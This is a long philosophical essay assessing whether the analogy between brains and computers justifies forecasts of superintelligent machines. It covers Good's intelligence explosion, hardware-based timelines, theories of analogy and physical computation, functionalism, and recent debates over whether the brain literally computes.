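# Whether the brain-computer analogy is a sound basis for predicting superintelligent computers

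## The argument from brains to superintelligent computers

The brain-computer analogy is the claim that brains and computers are alike in the respects that produce intelligence, so that facts about one support conclusions about the other. Since the mid-twentieth century, mathematicians, engineers and philosophers have used it to predict machines far more intelligent than any person. In its simplest form, the argument is that the brain is a kind of computer with a finite capacity, which can be estimated by counting its cells and the signals that pass between them. Computers grow more powerful every year, so they will eventually match and then pass the brain's capacity, and therefore its intelligence. Critics reply that minds and computers differ too much for this to work, and that a computer's speed and size are poor evidence of how intelligent it will be.

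The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it is good at only one task. People have general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across very different domains, and a superintelligent machine would have much more of it.

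### Four premises and a trend line

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A computer could carry out the processing that makes the brain intelligent.
2. It is possible to measure the brain's capacity and compare it with a computer's.
3. A machine of equal capacity will reach human-level intelligence.
4. Still more capacity will take it far beyond that level.

The conclusion is that computers with enough capacity will be superintelligent. A person can accept some of the premises and reject others. Someone might grant that a computer could in principle do what a brain does but deny that anyone knows how large the computer must be. Someone else might accept the measurement of the required size but doubt that a large computer would be clever without the right program.

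To get a date from the four premises, a forecaster has to add a hardware trend, usually Moore's law, the observation that the computing power a given sum buys doubles at a regular interval. Forecasters in the 1990s mostly put the interval at eighteen months to two years. If the brain performs B operations per second, today's machine performs M, and power doubles every d years, then machines will match the brain's speed in d × log₂(B/M) years. With a doubling time of eighteen months, closing a thousandfold gap takes ten doublings, or about fifteen years, and closing a millionfold gap takes about thirty years.

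Even a huge error in estimating the brain's computing power therefore changes the predicted date fairly little. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), Bostrom estimated that human-level intelligence would require between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Despite this thousandfold range, Moore's law implied that the hardware would arrive in 2004–2008 on the low estimate and 2015–2024 on the high one. After a similar calculation in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom added that "this leaves the software problem", and that it is harder to say rigorously how long that will take.

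### Neurons, parameters and computing power

A neuron is a nerve cell with branching fibres called dendrites, which mostly receive signals, and an axon, which passes signals to other neurons. A synapse is the junction between one neuron's axon and another's dendrite. Synapses differ in strength, and on the usual account much of learning consists of changes in those strengths.

An artificial neural network is a computer program that roughly copies this arrangement. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. These weights are the network's parameters, and people often compare a parameter to the strength of a synapse. The comparison is loose because a parameter is a stored number, while a synapse is a living structure that works through chemistry.

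The standard unit of computing power is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers (the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part). FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a machine performs each second. Older authors used "operations per second" or MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and the units don't convert exactly.

Training a network means running it on a large body of examples and adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. The total computation this takes, called training compute, is measured in FLOP, while the rate of computation needed to run the finished network is measured in FLOP/s. An estimate of how fast the brain works therefore helps predict what running a similar machine would require, but doesn't show how much computation the brain's learning took. That also depends on time. A machine that worked at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for twenty years, about the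 length of a human upbringing, would perform about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Machines also have an advantage over humans, who must each learn a field from scratch. As Bostrom pointed out, later systems could skip the training by loading the connection strengths of one that had already mastered the field.

### Where the argument came from

The idea that nerve cells compute goes back to 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described an idealised neuron that either fires or stays silent, and showed that networks of such neurons can carry out logical operations. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design some of the first electronic computers, compared them with the brain in *The Computer and the Brain*, an unfinished book published in 1958, after his death. He treated the brain as a computing machine, but noted that the computers of his day were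 much faster than neurons and did far fewer things at once.

The British statistician I. J. Good turned the comparison into a forecast of machines more intelligent than humans. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. He estimated the cost from the roughly ten billion neurons in the human cortex and guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen by 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it unlikely. In a note, he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as a business or a country can.

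Good (1965) gave the classic statement of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would be an "intelligence explosion". He thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could make it ultraintelligent for double the cost.

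The same paper makes an early comparison of the capacities of computers and brains. Good estimated that computers would probably become about a million times faster than the brain, but the brain has billions of neurons, each with thousands of synapses, all working in parallel. He concluded that the machine would probably have to be massively parallel too. But he doubted his own calculation, because neurons are unreliable and the brain may perform many operations merely to guard against their failures. A machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations.

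By the 1990s, the forecasts included numerical estimates. Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, multiplied neurons by connections by signals per second and expected a personal computer with the brain's processing capacity in 2012. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap machines with that capacity in the 2020s. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, got his figure by scaling up from the retina, and he acknowledged that such estimates "will depend on analogy and extrapolation". In a chapter preview, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he came close to stating premise 3 when he wrote that as general-purpose computers grew stronger than Deep Blue, the specialised machine that beat the world chess champion, they would "begin to match humans in more common skills".

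However, these authors thought a computer would need more than speed to become intelligent. Kurzweil wrote that speed and memory "will not automatically result in human-level intelligence", that the organisation of the hardware matters at least as much as its capacity, and that the machine would then have to learn, as people do over their first couple of decades. He proposed scanning brains and copying the organisation they revealed. Bostrom similarly thought that, besides the hardware, a machine that imitated the brain would need the right learning rules, an adequate starting structure and a rich supply of sensory input.

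The careful version of premise 3 is that a machine of equal capacity, *suitably organised and taught*, will reach human-level intelligence. This is much more plausible than the version without that condition, but less useful for forecasting, because there is no equivalent of Moore's law for how well machines are organised. Bostrom estimated that neuroscientists would need fifteen years to learn enough, and called that "a wild guess".

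### How to judge an argument from analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the common form of arguments from analogy. Two things are similar in certain known respects, and one of them has a further feature, so the other has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion doesn't follow with certainty, and nobody has found a rule that sorts good arguments of this form from bad ones. Counting similarities doesn't work, because many of them are irrelevant.

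The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes two conditions instead. In the familiar case, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the further feature. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would break it.

Benjamin Franklin's prediction about lightning does well by this standard. He knew that pointed metal attracted what he called the electrical fluid in the laboratory. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that this fluid shared with lightning, such as the colour of its light, its crooked path, its passage through metals and its power to melt them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he had no causal theory linking these properties to the attraction to points. But they all occurred together with that attraction in the laboratory, and lightning matched the electrical fluid wherever he could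 compare the two. So he predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning, and called for an experiment to test it.

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made a weaker argument in 1785, when he argued that the other planets may well have inhabitants. He reasoned that, like Earth, they orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but Reid had little reason to think that a moon or a daily rotation is what makes Earth habitable, and he knew almost nothing about the conditions on those planets that might matter more. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected the argument because of that ignorance.

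In this argument, the brain is the familiar case and general intelligence is the further feature. The known similarities are that both brains and computers take in signals, transform them and produce outputs, and that a neural network, like a brain, learns by changing the strength of many connections. The obvious difference is that one is living tissue and the other is silicon. That difference alone doesn't settle whether the argument works. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, even if the elements themselves are not similar. The argument therefore depends on whether the shared organisation is what makes the brain intelligent. Neuroscientists know much more about the brain than Reid knew about Mars, but they can't yet say which of its features produce general intelligence and which are merely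 how evolution happened to build it, so the argument falls somewhere between Franklin's and Reid's. Arguments from analogy often rest on such partial knowledge. Kenny Easwaran, in a review of Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, remarks that people typically turn to analogy in domains they don't yet understand well enough for stronger arguments.

In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued that much of the enthusiasm for neural networks fell well short of Franklin. He criticized people who built a network, observed that it was parallel and interconnected like a brain, and expected intelligence to appear. He pointed out that earthworms have neurons too. He compared the case with a computer chip that adds numbers. The solder beads on the chip look a little like the beads of an abacus, but the chip's designer can prove that it will add without mentioning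 an abacus. Similarly, someone who expects a network to be intelligent should be able to explain how without mentioning the brain.

Some commenters complained that nobody held the view Yudkowsky was attacking. He answered with the example of Artificial Development, an AI project that he said had received millions of dollars. Another commenter made what seems a better objection, that similar appearances often come from similar causes and so deserve some weight until there is evidence against them.

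Yudkowsky also claimed more than his argument supported when he wrote that building a neural network and expecting it to think was like building a computer in the shape of a little person and hoping it walks. A later reader commented that the passage had aged poorly, and it has, since the most capable AI systems are now neural networks. Their likeness to the brain was a decent hint about where to look, but it was a weak reason for confidence in 2008 because it applied equally to networks that could do almost nothing. People have changed their minds since then because of the networks' performance.

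### Four uses of the analogy

People have used the brain-computer analogy to support four different conclusions, and they don't stand or fall together.

| Use of the analogy | What it assumes | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that machine intelligence is possible | A computer could carry out the brain's processing | Proof that the brain's intelligence depends on something no computer can do |
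| Estimating how much computing power would be enough | Also, that the brain's capacity is measurable and that equal capacity, well organised, brings equal intelligence | Evidence that the estimate leaves out processes that intelligence depends on |
| Dating the arrival of such machines | Also, a hardware trend and some guess about software | A stalled trend, or software that takes much longer than the hardware |
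| Predicting that machines will go far beyond humans | That added capacity keeps adding intelligence past the human level | A ceiling, or returns that shrink to nothing |

If Moore's law had stopped in 2000, every date in the forecasts would have been wrong, but a thinking machine would have been just as possible. If the usual counts miss most of what happens inside a neuron, and the true figure for the brain is a million times higher, the estimate of sufficient computing power would be useless and the hardware date would slip by thirty years at the old rate of doubling, but the case for possibility would be unaffected. An objection to premise 1 is more serious. If no computer could do what makes the brain intelligent, the analogy would fail in all four uses, and anyone who still expected superintelligent machines would need a reason unrelated to brains.

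The analogy can most easily support the claim that intelligent machines are possible. A common guideline in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that an analogy is more plausible when its conclusion is weaker, and "a machine could be intelligent" is much weaker than "a machine will be intelligent by 2030". The brain is at least a physical object that thinks, and the philosopher David Chalmers builds on this by arguing that it is a mechanical system which a machine could emulate.

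The estimate of computing power describes how much would be enough to match the brain, though people often misread it as how much is necessary. If Good was right that the brain performs many operations only because its parts are unreliable, a machine might match it with much less. The estimate is therefore wrong only if it is too low. Bostrom made this point in a 2005 postscript about Blue Brain, a project to simulate brain tissue in fine detail. He wrote that success would give "hard evidence of an upper bound" on the computing power that human intelligence requires.

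The analogy gives the least support to the claim that computers will go far beyond humans. In an argument from analogy, the familiar case must already have the feature in question, and no human brain is superintelligent. Premise 4 instead extrapolates from the brain, and its defenders mostly support it with facts about computers. Bostrom gave three such reasons. First, faster processors would make a human-level machine think faster. He called this "weak superintelligence" because the machine's abilities would otherwise be about the same as ours. Second, machines could copy skills from one another. Third, AI systems would help to build better AI systems, as Good had said.

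Comparing species gives a rough test of whether bigger brains are more intelligent, and whales suggest that they aren't always. Good cited an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, and joked that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. Bostrom conceded that whales and dolphins have larger cortices than people but lack human-level abstract understanding and language, so a large cortex is apparently not sufficient for these abilities. He suspected that a few fairly simple differences in structure explain the gap. Even if he is right, whales remain a counterexample to any forecast based on size alone, though they are not evidence against the possibility of an intelligent machine.

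## What it means to say that the brain is a computer

Premise 1 holds that a computer could carry out the processing that makes the brain intelligent. People often shorten this to "the brain is a computer", but that phrase covers at least four different claims, and much of the quarrel about it comes from people defending one claim against attacks on another:

- The computer is a useful metaphor for the brain.
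- A computer could simulate the brain.
- The brain computes.
- The brain is organised like a digital stored-program machine, in which a processor follows a list of instructions from a separate memory.

The brain-computer metaphor is common in everyday speech. People complain that they can't process all this information, and say that a laptop is sleeping. Baria and Cross (2021), in *The brain is a computer is a brain*, point out that people use the language of minds and machines to describe each other. The words "computer", which originally meant a person who did calculations, and "memory" were both used of people before they were used of machines. The neuroscientist Romain Brette (2022), in *Brains as Computers*, thinks the comparison appeals to us partly because engineers described their machines in mental terms, which neuroscientists then borrowed back. A metaphor like this can suggest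 experiments, but it can't support predictions about superintelligent computers.

Hardly anyone believes that the brain is organised like a desktop computer. Even Brette, one of the fiercest critics of the comparison, grants that no one thinks people have a hard drive and USB ports. A conventional processor carries out its instructions largely in sequence and fetches data from numbered locations in memory. The brain's neurons all work at once, and the connections that carry its signals also hold much of what it has learned.

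Premise 1 needs only the claim about simulation, or something close to it, so it doesn't require the brain to run an algorithm. A computer can simulate things that don't compute. Astronomers calculate where Mars will be next year, but Mars isn't following an algorithm. Brette gives the example of the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the voltage across a neuron's membrane. Computers solve these equations in small steps of time, but the voltage in a living neuron doesn't change in those steps. Brette rightly concludes that the brain may run no algorithm even if a computer can simulate it.

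Whether a simulation can do the job of the real thing depends on what the job is. The philosopher John Searle, whose Chinese room argument denies that running a program is enough for understanding, remarked that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, use the same point to argue that computation can't produce consciousness. But a simulated chess player can win real games, because its moves only have to be good ones. If general intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems, then a simulation that does both has it, whether or not it feels anything.

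The premise requires a little more than a simulation that is possible in principle. The machine must also run fast enough to be useful and have some way to receive problems and deliver answers. But it can leave out any part of the brain that contributes nothing to intelligence.

Most critics dispute either that the brain computes or that it resembles a digital machine. The main exceptions are Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who deny that mathematics can model a system as complex as the brain well enough for a computer to emulate it.

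### Watt's governor

In a 1995 paper, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used a steam engine to show how something could do a fairly clever job without computing. In the late eighteenth century, James Watt wanted to keep an engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed while the load and steam pressure varied. Van Gelder first described a computational solution, in which a device repeatedly measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, the device measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change, works out how far to turn the throttle valve, and turns it.

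Watt instead used a centrifugal governor, no part of which performs a calculation. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage between the arms and the valve lets in less steam. The engine then slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

Van Gelder described the arms with an equation:

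d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt)

In this equation θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, n is a constant for the gearing, l is the length of the arms, g is the acceleration due to gravity and r is a constant for the friction at the hinges. The first term describes the outward push on the arms, the second the downward pull and the third the damping. The engine has its own equation, in which the speed depends on the valve and therefore on θ. So the speed and the angle are always changing each other, and there is no sequence of steps.

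Van Gelder (1998), in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, contrasted this picture with the dominant view that cognitive agents are digital computers. He proposed that they are instead dynamical systems, whose states change continuously according to equations like the one above. The blog post *What else could it be?* (2010) summarises a cognitive process, on this view, as a path through the space of a system's possible states.

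The example is meant to weaken the case that the brain computes, and it may do so, but it doesn't weaken premise 1, because both governors would work. Engineers now routinely control engine speed with digital electronics. Even if the brain resembles Watt's governor in every important respect, a computer might still do what the brain does by another method, just as van Gelder's imaginary device would have controlled the engine. The remaining difficulty is speed, because the digital device has to finish each round of measurement and calculation before the engine drifts too far, while Watt's arms respond continuously.

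### When a physical thing computes

Whether Watt's governor is itself computing depends on what computing is. Alan Turing gave the most famous account in 1936, when he modelled what a human clerk does with pencil and paper. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol on one square, and a fixed table determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters next. A function is computable if some Turing machine can work out its value for every input. According to the Church–Turing thesis, the computable functions include every function that a person could work out by following a mechanical recipe.

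Turing's account defines precisely what machines can compute, but it doesn't identify which physical objects are computing. The philosopher Corey Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, compares it to number theory. Number theory can be used to determine whether a number is prime, but not to decide how many clouds are in a photograph. Similarly, a Turing machine could compute the swing of the governor's arms to any desired accuracy, and we still wouldn't know whether the governor itself computes.

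The mapping account is the simplest way to fill this gap. On this account, an object performs a computation if its physical states can be paired with the states of the computation so that the object moves from state to state in step with the computation.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that if a system runs a program whenever its physical states can be matched to the program's states, then everything runs programs. Suppose a simple program alternates between two states, A and B, for seven steps. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because outside influences keep disturbing it, so over seven moments it passes through seven different states, r₁ to r₇. Let A mean "r₁ or r₃ or r₅ or r₇" and B mean "r₂ or r₄ or r₆". Under these labels the rock has gone through ABABABA, so it has run the program. Putnam thought the same method would work for every program of this general type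 and every ordinary object. Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall had the right structure.

If Putnam and Searle are right, the claim that the brain computes is true but trivial. Van Gelder's contrast between the two governors would also disappear, because Watt's governor would be running the computational governor's program, as well as unrelated programs such as WordStar.

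David Chalmers objected in the 1990s that Putnam assigns these labels after the event, and that they cover only what the rock happened to do. A computer that adds 2 and 3, by contrast, would also have given the right answer if someone had typed 2 and 4. Chalmers therefore required the pairing to hold for states that the object could have been in but wasn't. He found this still too weak, because an object with little more than a clock and a dial could pass the test for any program that takes no input. So he added that when a computation has many parts, each part must match a separate part of the object. A program with a hundred bits of memory needs a hundred separate physical elements that affect one another just as the program specifies, so a wall is extremely unlikely to implement WordStar in this sense.

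On Chalmers's account, nearly everything computes something, though rarely anything interesting. Watt's governor moves lawfully through its range of angles, so it roughly implements a computation that describes its movements. It doesn't implement van Gelder's program, because it has no parts corresponding to the separate steps of measuring, comparing and calculating.

Other philosophers hold the semantic account, which says that to compute is to manipulate representations, or states that stand for something. Jerry Fodor's slogan was "there is no computation without representation". On this view, a rock doesn't compute because its states don't stand for anything.

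The governor is a harder case. Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, because the two constantly act on each other. The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, since it varies with the speed and the valve linkage uses it as a stand-in. Van Gelder's own equation supports Bechtel. When the arms settle at a steady angle, it reduces to cos θ = g/(l(nω)²), so the speed can be worked out from the angle. If the arms are half a metre long, a spindle that turns sixty times a minute holds them at about 60 degrees, and one that turns seventy times a minute holds them at about 69. The angle lags behind while the engine's speed is changing, but a thermometer also lags and still represents the temperature. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blog post by a longtime admirer of van Gelder's argument,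 admits that Bechtel might have been right.

However, it may be too easy to attribute representations to a system. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, 2020) gave a mathematically valid description of the Watt governor as a device that infers what the engine is doing and reduces its own prediction errors. Baltieri took this as a warning that the predictions may belong to the observer's description, though he thought the framework was still useful for building models.

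Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation doesn't require representation. A physical system computes, on this account, if it is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate certain states according to a rule that depends only on differences between those states, not on what they are made of. He calls such states medium-independent. A stomach has a function, but digestion isn't a computation because it depends on particular chemicals, whereas addition can be done equally well with voltages, gears or beads. A rock doesn't compute because it has no function. Watt's governor has one, but it is to regulate the flow of steam through a pipe, which requires a physical valve. On a natural reading of Piccinini's account, the governor therefore isn't a computer, although an engineer could probably remove its spindle and arms and use them as part of one.

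Bishop and Nasuto object that even this account depends on an observer, because someone has to decide where the mechanism ends and which physical differences count as different states. The objection has some force, but the need for such decisions doesn't by itself show that the computation isn't real. Anatomists also have to decide where the heart ends and the blood vessels begin, and hearts still pump blood. In any case, Bishop and Nasuto are mainly concerned with consciousness, and they leave open the possibility of building a conscious artificial system.

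The choice between these accounts has more effect on premise 2, which is about measuring the brain's capacity. If Watt's governor performs no operations, there are none to count, but an engineer could still work out how many a digital replacement would need. A controller that checked the engine's speed 100 times a second and did 20 arithmetic operations each time would perform 2,000 operations per second. That figure describes the replacement, and a better program might lower it. Likewise, if the brain doesn't literally compute, any figure for its computing power describes what a digital replacement would need.

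### Minds in other materials

Premise 1 assumes that materials other than neurons can do the brain's work. Philosophers usually defend this with functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the job it does. On this view, pain is the state that injury typically causes and that makes a creature wince, worry and try to make it stop. Anything that plays this role is pain, whatever it is made of. Functionalism leads naturally to multiple realizability, the thesis that the same mental state or process can occur in different physical materials.

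Putnam used multiple realizability in the 1960s to argue against the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. If pain were one particular physical and chemical state, every creature that feels pain would have to be capable of that state. An octopus's nervous system is very unlike ours, yet octopuses probably feel pain. Putnam thought it much more likely that people and octopuses share a functional state than a chemical one.

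Putnam then went further, reasoning, as Bishop and Nasuto explain, that the same Turing machine can run on different hardware, that the same psychological state can occur in different organisms, and that an organism's psychological states are alike in what they do. He concluded that the best explanation was that mental states are states of something like a Turing machine. This is a version of the computational theory of mind, the family of views that thinking is a form of computation.

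The step from functions to computations is the weaker part of the argument. Wings can also be made of feathers, skin or aluminium, but flying isn't a computation. Multiple realizability leads to premise 1 only if we also assume that thinking is more like adding numbers than like flying, in that the pattern of changes matters and the physical force doesn't. This is quite plausible for problem-solving, since the answer to a problem is the same whether a person speaks it or a printer prints it. Putnam himself later abandoned the theory, and his argument about the rock was part of his case against it.

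The main objection to multiple realizability is that its defenders describe mental states roughly but brain states in fine detail. Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that this is why philosophers count human pain and octopus pain as the same mental state but different brain states. If both were described in fine detail, the pains would probably differ too, and if both were described roughly, the brain states might turn out to be the same. Bechtel and Mundale added that neuroscientists regularly identify the same brain areas across species, which would be strange if the physical details varied freely. Lawrence Shapiro made the related argument that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are not two different ways of pulling a cork, because the metal doesn't affect how they work.

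These are good objections to Putnam's original argument, but premise 1 can survive them. It doesn't require a machine to have the same mental states as a person, however those states are described. A machine could solve the same problems through different states. Shapiro's corkscrews are even slightly encouraging for the premise. If neurons and circuits differed only as steel and aluminium corkscrews do, they would not be an example of multiple realizability, but engineers could still build an intelligent machine from circuits.

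The objection is more serious if the brain's function depends so closely on its material that no other material could play the same role. The comparison with corkscrews can't rule this out, and it is now one of the main issues among people who study how neuroscientists use computers.

### The dispute over neuroscience

In 2022 the neuroscientist Blake Richards and the AI researcher Timothy Lillicrap argued that the debate over whether the brain is a computer was a waste of time because the two sides were using different definitions. Computer scientists, they wrote, use "computer" for any physical machinery that could in theory compute any computable function. This definition covers DNA computers and quantum computers but not a thrown ball, which can only trace out a parabola. It also covers the brain, because a person with pencil and paper can follow any program given enough time, and because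 networks of real neurons can presumably do whatever artificial neural networks can. Most other people use the word for a human-made device that works through its input one step at a time, and brains clearly don't fit that definition. Richards and Lillicrap suggested that scientists state which definition they mean, and then ask what kind of computer the brain is.

This clarifies a good deal, but it does little to support the prediction of intelligent machines. On Richards and Lillicrap's definition, the brain can do whatever a computer can do. Premise 1 requires the reverse, that a computer can do whatever the brain does to be intelligent. They briefly addressed the reverse claim, observing that no one has convincingly shown a brain solving a problem that no algorithm can solve. But that observation is equally relevant whether or not we call the brain a computer.

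The definition is also very broad. Apart from limits of memory and time, a home computer from 1982 satisfies it, and so does a patient clerk. Being a computer in this sense therefore has almost no connection with being intelligent. Baria and Cross compare definitions that are true but misleading to calling a gun a hole-puncher, which is literally correct because a gun puts holes in things.

Brette objected that the words "in theory" make Richards and Lillicrap's definition too broad. Someone with a big enough pile of electronic components could in theory wire up a circuit for any computable function, but the pile isn't a computer, because it can't take instructions. For Brette, a computer has to be programmable, and the brain is no more programmable than the pile.

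Richards and Lillicrap's best answer is that a person with a pencil can follow a new set of instructions without anyone rewiring their brain. Until the mid-twentieth century, people did this work for a living. Brette seems to have been unsure whether this makes a person a computer. In 2022 he allowed that an educated person who follows instructions might be one in a literal but trivial sense. In his later book *The Brain, In Theory*, he denied that a brain or a person could be a computer in any literal sense.

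In *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt* (2026), Brette asks who or what could program a brain. Evolution is one candidate, but genes specify proteins and influence how the brain develops; they don't set the strength of individual synapses. Evolution also has no goal, and calling it a programmer brings back intelligent design. The other candidate is the brain itself, since learning changes its connections. But Brette points out that those changes follow the brain's own rules and can't produce just any result, so a cat, for example, can't program itself to play chess.

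Brette traces the confusion to the way scientists build models. McCulloch and Pitts's networks can carry out any logical operation, but only if someone chooses the right connection strengths. A modeller treats those strengths as parameters, which stay fixed while the model runs, and the activity of the neurons as variables, which change according to the model's laws. In *大脑是不是一台计算机？* ("Is the brain a computer?"), a review of the book, 王 (2026) explains the difference with a desk lamp. The setting of the dimmer is a parameter because a person chooses it. The temperature of the bulb is a variable because it rises by itself once the current is on. Brette claims that the brain has no such parameters, because its own activity changes synaptic strengths all the time, which makes them variables too.

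This is a strong argument against calling the brain a programmed machine. It is weaker as a contrast between brains and artificial neural networks, because training also changes a network's weights according to a fixed rule, and engineers don't choose them one by one. 王 similarly objects that Brette is attacking the computer of 1958, in which program and machine were neatly separated, at a time when nobody can fully explain how the most powerful AI systems reach their answers. Brette could reply that engineers still choose the training rule and the examples, and can overwrite any weight. That's true, and nobody can do the same to a brain. But these differences concern how a system got its connections and who can change them, and two systems with very different histories can still solve the same problems.

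Brette also recognises that the absence of a programmer doesn't settle whether the brain computes. A simple pocket calculator computes, even though its user can't program it. In his 2022 paper he argued that people who say the brain computes rarely explain what they mean. If they mean only that we can tell where a sound is coming from, they could say that we hear where it is. If they mean that the brain locates the sound through a series of elementary operations, they need to find those operations.

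Maley tries to provide the missing explanation. On his version of the semantic account, a computing device manipulates representations through a mechanism that responds only to the property that does the representing. In his example, a digital computer represents the number 86 by its binary digits, 1010110, with perhaps five volts for each 1 and zero volts for each 0. An analog electronic computer could represent it by putting a single element at 86 volts. Changing the voltages in the right way is a computation in either machine, but warming the circuit with a hair dryer isn't, because the temperature doesn't represent anything.

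Analog and digital computers thus differ in how they represent numbers. A digital computer uses digits, while an analog computer uses a physical quantity that increases with the number. A slide rule, for example, multiplies two numbers by adding lengths that stand for their logarithms. Human clerks used slide rules alongside pencil and paper, but Turing left slide rules out of his account because he was only trying to capture work with symbols.

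Maley thinks the brain is probably an analog computer, and his main example is a moth. Noctuid moths have an organ that picks up the calls of hunting bats, and certain neurons fire faster when the call is louder. When the firing rate is low, the bat is far away and the moth steers away from the sound. When the rate is high, the bat is close, and the moth flies erratically or folds its wings and drops. The firing rate represents how near the bat is, and the moth's nervous system uses it to select a response. Maley says that the claim that the brain is a computer is therefore an ordinary scientific hypothesis, which would be false if the brain had no representations or if its mechanisms responded to the wrong properties. He and the philosopher Oron Shagrir defend the view that the brain is literally a computer in *The mind-brain is a computer, but what is (neural) computation?* (2025).

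The best reply to Maley is that the hypothesis is only as clear as the idea of representation. Brette asks for an account of how a representation in the brain could be correct or incorrect. The arm angle of Watt's governor rises with the engine's speed and controls the valve, much as the firing rate in the moth rises with the loudness of the bat and controls the wings. Without such an account, it is hard to see why the governor doesn't compute if the moth does. Maley might accept that a governor is a very simple analog computer. In *Embodied cognition as analog computation* (2018), the philosopher Alistair Isaac argues that van Gelder's followers relied too much on intuitions about simple devices like the governor. He recommends a comparison with richer analog machines, such as the MONIAC, a computer that models a national economy with flowing water.

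If the brain is an analog computer, a digital machine can't copy its method exactly, but Maley notes that digital computers can approximate analog computations. The precision required depends on how precise the brain is. Suppose a neural signal ranges over 100 millivolts and random noise shifts it by about one millivolt. The neurons that receive it can then distinguish roughly a hundred levels, and a digital machine can record the signal's level in seven bits. Since real neurons are noisy, voltage differences smaller than the noise probably don't matter to intelligence. Analog processing is therefore a small problem for premise 1, though it may affect how much computing power the machine needs.

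The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta raises the harder problem of how much of the brain a model can safely leave out. Her book *The Brain Abstracted*, which won the 2025 Lakatos Award (Haueis, 2026, *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*), starts from the fact that the brain is too complicated to study without simplifying it. In *Artifacts and levels of abstraction* (2022), she examines a popular way of simplifying it that comes from the vision scientist David Marr. Marr proposed studying any information-processing system at three levels: what it computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and what physical parts carry the algorithm out. He introduced the idea with a cash register. The register's task is addition, it might use Arabic or Roman numerals, and its parts might be gears or transistors. An investigator can understand the addition without knowing anything about the parts.

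Describing a cash register as a computer works because people designed it to compute. Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists extend this description to the brain by analogy. In *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*, she writes that the analogy lets them sort the brain's features into those that process information and those that provide "mere metabolic support", and then ignore the second group. She thinks this is useful, but that it is a mistake to treat the resulting models as literal descriptions of the brain.

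Sprevak, in *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, agrees with her about simplification but denies that it makes the computer a mere analogy. We simplify real computers too, and nobody concludes that they compute only metaphorically. A pocket calculator literally computes sums, but it doesn't strictly compute addition, because addition is defined for infinitely many pairs of numbers and the calculator handles only those that fit on its display. Programmers describe what a computer is doing by referring to the code they wrote, although another program, called a compiler, has usually reorganised that code heavily before the machine runs it.

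Chirimuuta accepted the point about simplification and gave a different reason. We know that calculators compute because engineers built them so that their parts would behave as the mathematics requires. Engineers also design digital computers so that the software can ignore the hardware. Evolution had no reason to keep function and material separate, and in living things the two usually depend heavily on each other. Sprevak answered that evolution might still have produced a computer, since animals have to solve well-defined computational problems to survive, and selection favours brains that solve them. This seems right, but it doesn't fully answer her objection, because a brain could solve such problems very well in a way that depends on the details of its chemistry.

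Chirimuuta also holds that the brain's complexity is an "insurmountable obstacle" to a single general theory of how it produces cognition. The commentary *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?* questions this, arguing that complexity alone doesn't show that no such theory is possible. Even if no such theory is possible, the prediction of intelligent machines could still be right, because engineers might build a machine that solves problems as well as people do without having a theory of how people do it.

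Chirimuuta's argument most weakens estimates of the brain's computing power that rely on counting neurons, synapses and signals. Forecasters who make these estimates assume that the parts they count process information and that the rest only supports them. She argues that this division comes from the way people design computers, and that nobody has yet shown that it holds in the brain. She limits her argument to digital computers and allows that analog machines, in which function and material are less separate, may be much closer to the brain.

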